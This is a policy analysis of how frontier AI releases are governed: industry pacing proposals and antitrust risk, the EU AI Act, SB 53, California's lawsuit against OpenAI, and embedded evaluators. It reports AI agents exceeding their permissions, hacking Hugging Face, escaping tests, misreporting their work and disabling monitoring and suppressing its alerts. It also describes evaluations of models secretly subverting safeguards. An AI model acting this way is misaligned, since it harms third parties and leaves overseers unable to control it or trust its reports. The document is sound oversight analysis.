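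Felstead writes that frontier AI may be different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might accept that. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government can't restrain. The federal agencies could help by publishing guidance on when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits, as a March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed. Felstead does not want a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

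### Amodei's call for joint pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

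He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A July letter reported by Fortune (2026) had already warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set such a pace.

Each of the three steps in Amodei's plan addresses a different part of the two-company problem. First, embedded evaluators would let outsiders confirm that a company was waiting. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, so that no company had to wait alone. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone's permission. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*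 (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for the second step, so that competing developers could discuss joint limits.

His rivals replied within two days. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects their posts:

- Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law.
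- Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right."
- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the direction correct, said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

In these replies, no company committed to a slower pace or a particular limit. A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, even if it would prefer to be the only one that doesn't.

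Others doubted the motive. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, said nothing was stopping the companies from slowing down on their own, and that demanding regulation before doing so looked like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established developers could afford to follow the rules he wants.

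Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). The critics have a point about incentives, since an agreement among today's leaders to improve their models more slowly would reduce competition among them. But a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. A better test of a proposal is whether it restricts only the most capable models and whether it keeps the companies from discussing prices or customers.

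Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

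If courts accepted this reasoning, executives would have good reason to stop discussing safety limits in public, where outsiders can at least examine what they say. An American waiver wouldn't remove all of the risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies would have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

### Leading by example

Amodei's other answer to competition is the "race to the top", the pressure that one company's good practices put on the rest. In the two-company example, this would add to the value of waiting. If a reputation for care were worth more than 1 to a company, it would wait without any penalty or agreement.

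The strategy works best for a company at the front, but a company that stays at the front speeds up the whole field. Amodei calls this "a real tension". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he could cite the months it held back Mythos and its six-week training delay. He accepts that a company can also lead by example from second place, though with less influence.

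thezvi seizes on that admission. If Anthropic can set an example without leading, he sees less reason for it to push the frontier forward, since doing so encourages others to race towards more dangerous AI as well as towards better practices. A defender could reply that rivals copy the company that is winning, and that customers would ignore a careful developer with a mediocre model. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind them.

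### Google and China

Google has said more about slowing down than it has visibly done. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Google is not publicly known to have paused training for safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though it may have delayed work privately. It announced Gemini 4 Argon 18 days after Amodei's essay and opened it to the public 13 days later. The phased release limited early access to the model, but it was not a slowdown in development.

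No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have slowed down for safety in response to the essay. Alberto quotes a passage from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, is puzzled that a government so ready to suppress possible harms isn't already trying to slow AI research. Beijing may think the danger is smaller than Amodei does, or see little point in slowing down while it is behind.

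A newer race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, deals with this second possibility. Two players choose whether to race or pause, based on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how much they doubt that the prize exists. Both may pause, or both may race. Both may also want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard hurries to catch up.

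The newspaper's commentator thinks Amodei has planned for the last of these cases, because he wants to restrict China's supply of chips while America slows down. In the model, however, the laggard stops hurrying when it comes to believe a catastrophe would do more harm, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. On this view, evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could slow Chinese developers more than export controls would, if they believed it.

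Amodei proposes some agreements with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through shared tests before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. It would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

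## Laws, courts and outside evaluators

A government can influence a release decision by making a company disclose what it knows, requiring tests or audits, blocking or withdrawing a product, or making the company pay for harm afterwards. Only blocking stops a launch directly. The other measures give the company reasons to stop the launch itself, such as the risk of an embarrassing report or a large fine.

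### Which laws can stop a launch

| Law | Who it covers | When it applies | What officials can do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with extra safety duties for the most capable models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Require disclosure and tests, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
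| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | Require disclosure, seek penalties in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much the same companies | From 1 January 2027 | Require disclosure, seek penalties in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

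Of these three laws, only the EU's lets regulators stop a launch. The European Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate a model itself, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, so officials would have to learn of the danger before the launch or take the model off the market afterwards.

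So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests it sent on 29 August. One asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the Commission's inquiries an investigation, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said an investigation might come later. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not restricted any general-purpose model under these powers.

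It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company has not yet released. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Its legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Neither law allows the state to stop a launch or requires an independent audit. Anthropic's *Policy on the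 AI Exponential* proposes adding regular outside evaluation.

SB 53 gives the state some power over launches, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, launching early violates the law. The developer can avoid this by promising less, or by changing the framework and explaining why. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can give the state one document and follow another in practice.

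SB 53's definitions also leave gaps. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel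 and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

The danger an employee reports doesn't have to be illegal, which addresses one complaint in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who objected to adult mode would probably not qualify. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, though other laws may help.

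The European Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for technology workers and can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Reports from insiders are especially useful when a regulator doesn't yet know which questions to ask.

### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Accord is voluntary and gives no official the power to stop a launch or fine a company that ignores it. A company that falsely told the public it was complying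 might still face a claim under consumer-protection law.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection nationally, is investigating the whole industry, but such investigations can take years (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The government can move much faster when it finds a suitable law, as it did in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Representative Ted Lieu called this an awkward use of an export law (Mandiner, 2026, *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*).

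Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete stop. The Frontier Act, introduced the same month, would go further by creating a system of licensed outside assessors and letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Legislators were still debating how to regulate AI in mid-November.

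In the meantime, politicians who want a model withdrawn have to persuade the company. Senator Chris Van Hollen said in September that GPT-6 Astra should leave public use immediately if OpenAI could not guarantee safety and monitor the model effectively, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), but OpenAI kept it on sale.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on two older bodies of law that do not mention AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community.

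The complaint centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which allegedly involved about 700 agents over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta adds that agents in internal use could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, as OpenAI had reported in October.

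The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could give the impression of 80 similar attacks. The figure is still higher than any OpenAI had given the public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

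Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The best public evidence for this is OpenAI's admission that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. That was a serious failure, but its cause is unclear. Managers may have wanted to save time or may have underestimated the danger. OpenAI can cite its training pauses and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it puts safety first, but these all came after the attack.

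The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and develop and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalty for each defendant would be:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

The penalty for a single violation is trivial for OpenAI, but a court can count many violations in the same case. In a case against Johnson & Johnson, California's courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and the penalties came to $302 million. A court order would affect future launches more than the penalties would, since a judge could require particular safeguards before OpenAI tests a dangerous model.

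OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The company also denies stonewalling. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations.

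The case could reveal more about what happened even if the state doesn't win. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account. Internal messages might show who knew about the weak monitoring and why nobody fixed it before the test. A settlement before trial could keep much of this from the public.

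Other plaintiffs want courts to restrict development more directly. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Such an order would amount to a licensing system created by a judge. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court to halt further development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. A judge may hesitate to issue such a broad order, because courts usually decide whether a company has broken the law, not how fast an industry should develop its products.

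### Why outsiders can't easily check a delay

To confirm that a company delayed a model for safety, an outsider would need to know the original date, the evidence that led to the delay and the date work restarted. Companies rarely publish all three. Customers can compare an announced launch date with the actual one, but companies seldom announce when they plan to start training.

Tech Trenches criticizes the delay to Anthropic's next model because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The same problem affects Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. Anthropic exempts safety work from the wait and decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It has not said that anyone outside will check the 14 days or see a log of which projects used the model.

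Securities law provides a partial check, because investors could sue Anthropic if its prospectus misdescribed the training delay. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably delayed something. But the prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month without giving the original and revised dates. Investors also have no particular reason to ask whether the extra weeks made the model safer, and a company could describe a delay to them accurately even if it used the time poorly.

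Regulators have had similar trouble getting information about incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to disclose can't solve that problem, because a company can report only what its monitoring has found.

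An outside evaluator could verify that a company had delayed training without revealing trade secrets. The company could give the evaluator its training schedule and its conditions for starting in advance. The evaluator could then compare the schedule with the computing cluster's records and publish only whether the company had waited and met its conditions. The evaluator would need access to those records and permission to report a bad result.

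### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in a post quoted by The Indian Express. This matched a commitment Anthropic had made the same day. An employee can usually read internal discussions, talk to colleagues and follow up on something unexpected. An evaluator who could do the same might find a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

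OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued. It gave them access to some of the resources its researchers use, which may include unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The table draws on thezvi's account of the terms and on ITPro.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
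| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its findings, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | General lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

A team of six at Apollo will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to follow this with a second stage of about eight weeks in early 2027. That stage is the most relevant to launches, because Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions.

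METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has agreed in principle to let METR assess OpenAI's monitoring in a second assessment, but they have not yet settled its scope.

Apollo's publication terms give it some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

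The limits on contact with staff are stricter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee would therefore be unable to speak to them privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none had access to Slack, where employees discuss their work.

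OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. An evaluator who works with several rivals could carry valuable secrets from one to another, so some restrictions are reasonable. But OpenAI could handle that risk with confidentiality agreements, as it does with its own employees, without needing to know the name of everyone who wants to talk.

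thezvi calls the agreements valuable but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. They may resent the company, but they also know from experience how it deals with evaluators. Whatever the truth about the firings, employees now have more reason to be careful about what they tell an outsider.

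### METR's stay at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement began before either company made its September promise. METR worked inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its report on 5 November. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic had warned about AI speeding up AI development, so the report is some evidence that embedded evaluators can publish findings that are unwelcome to the company.

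Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. METR was on site at Anthropic shortly before the prospectus disclosed the training delay, but its main findings are about the speed of research and don't confirm the training schedule. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators since making its commitment in September. If these evaluators have access to the training schedule, they could be the first outsiders to confirm when training starts.

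thezvi doubts that either company will give evaluators the full access of an employee. Even a developer with no wrongdoing to hide has research secrets, and letting outsiders see them is expensive and annoying. A legal duty would give all the leading developers the same burden, so that none would lose out by being more open than its rivals.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei proposes such a duty in his November essay, along with four other rules for developers at or near the frontier. Mathur summarises them:

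- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks of a new frontier model, including its alignment, monitoring and security, before training it or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outside organisation would test models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal deployment if they judged the risk unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent people with employee-like access would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate.
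- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model beyond set levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

The second and fifth principles would change release decisions the most. A company that failed a test could no longer decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra in September. The rules would also cover training and internal use, so officials could act before a model reached the public.

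In the same essay, Amodei argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care. thezvi agrees with both points but wants to know what would make the audits effective. He writes that the major developers already test their models, and that a company determined to satisfy an auditor on paper could probably produce a harmless-looking risk report.

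Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its work and exceeded its permissions. Officials could not have used the draft bill to stop that model unless they could connect those faults to an imminent risk on that scale.

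The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The state measures under debate include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned earlier ideas into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to include. This is a fair explanation for leaving out the speed limit, but not for the high bar on blocking a model, because Amodei had already called in June for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

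### Objections to a power to block

A regulator can block dangerous models only if it can test them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposal that would require models to be tested by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre would have no power to block a model, and a developer could launch if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. If the centre had too few staff to meet the deadline, developers could therefore release models that it hadn't finished testing.

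A rough calculation gives an idea of the staff needed. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and a team needs six weeks to test each one:

5 × 4 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.3 teams

The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, the government could do the tests itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors. Three teams would be enough if the models arrived at regular intervals, but rivals often launch within weeks of each other. If all five developers submitted a model in the same month, two would have to wait. Removing the deadline would protect the public from a rushed approval, but would also let an understaffed office delay a harmless product.

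A company that chooses and pays its own private assessor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's June framework would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. It would also have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

Officials could also misuse a power to block. They might hold up a company that had criticised the president, or favour one that had invested in a politically important state. The Fable 5 order showed that the government can quickly take a product off the market without explaining its concern in detail. Requiring officials to persuade a judge, as Anthropic's draft did, would protect companies better but slow the response to a real emergency. A law could instead allow a short emergency order that lapses unless a court extends it.

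Tech Trenches objects that large companies can pay for tests and evaluators and endure a long wait much more easily than a newcomer can. The rules would apply only near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt, but a company trying to catch up would become subject to them just as it became a serious competitor. Public funding for the tests would reduce this burden, but it wouldn't help with the 60 to 90 days of lost research, which would set back a small company with little cash proportionally more.

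President Trump objects to strong regulation altogether, and wrote in September that it would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Some of Amodei's other critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants Congress to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal as well as civil liability for developers whose AI breaks the law. The threat of prison could influence an executive who sees a fine as a business expense, but prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew before the launch.
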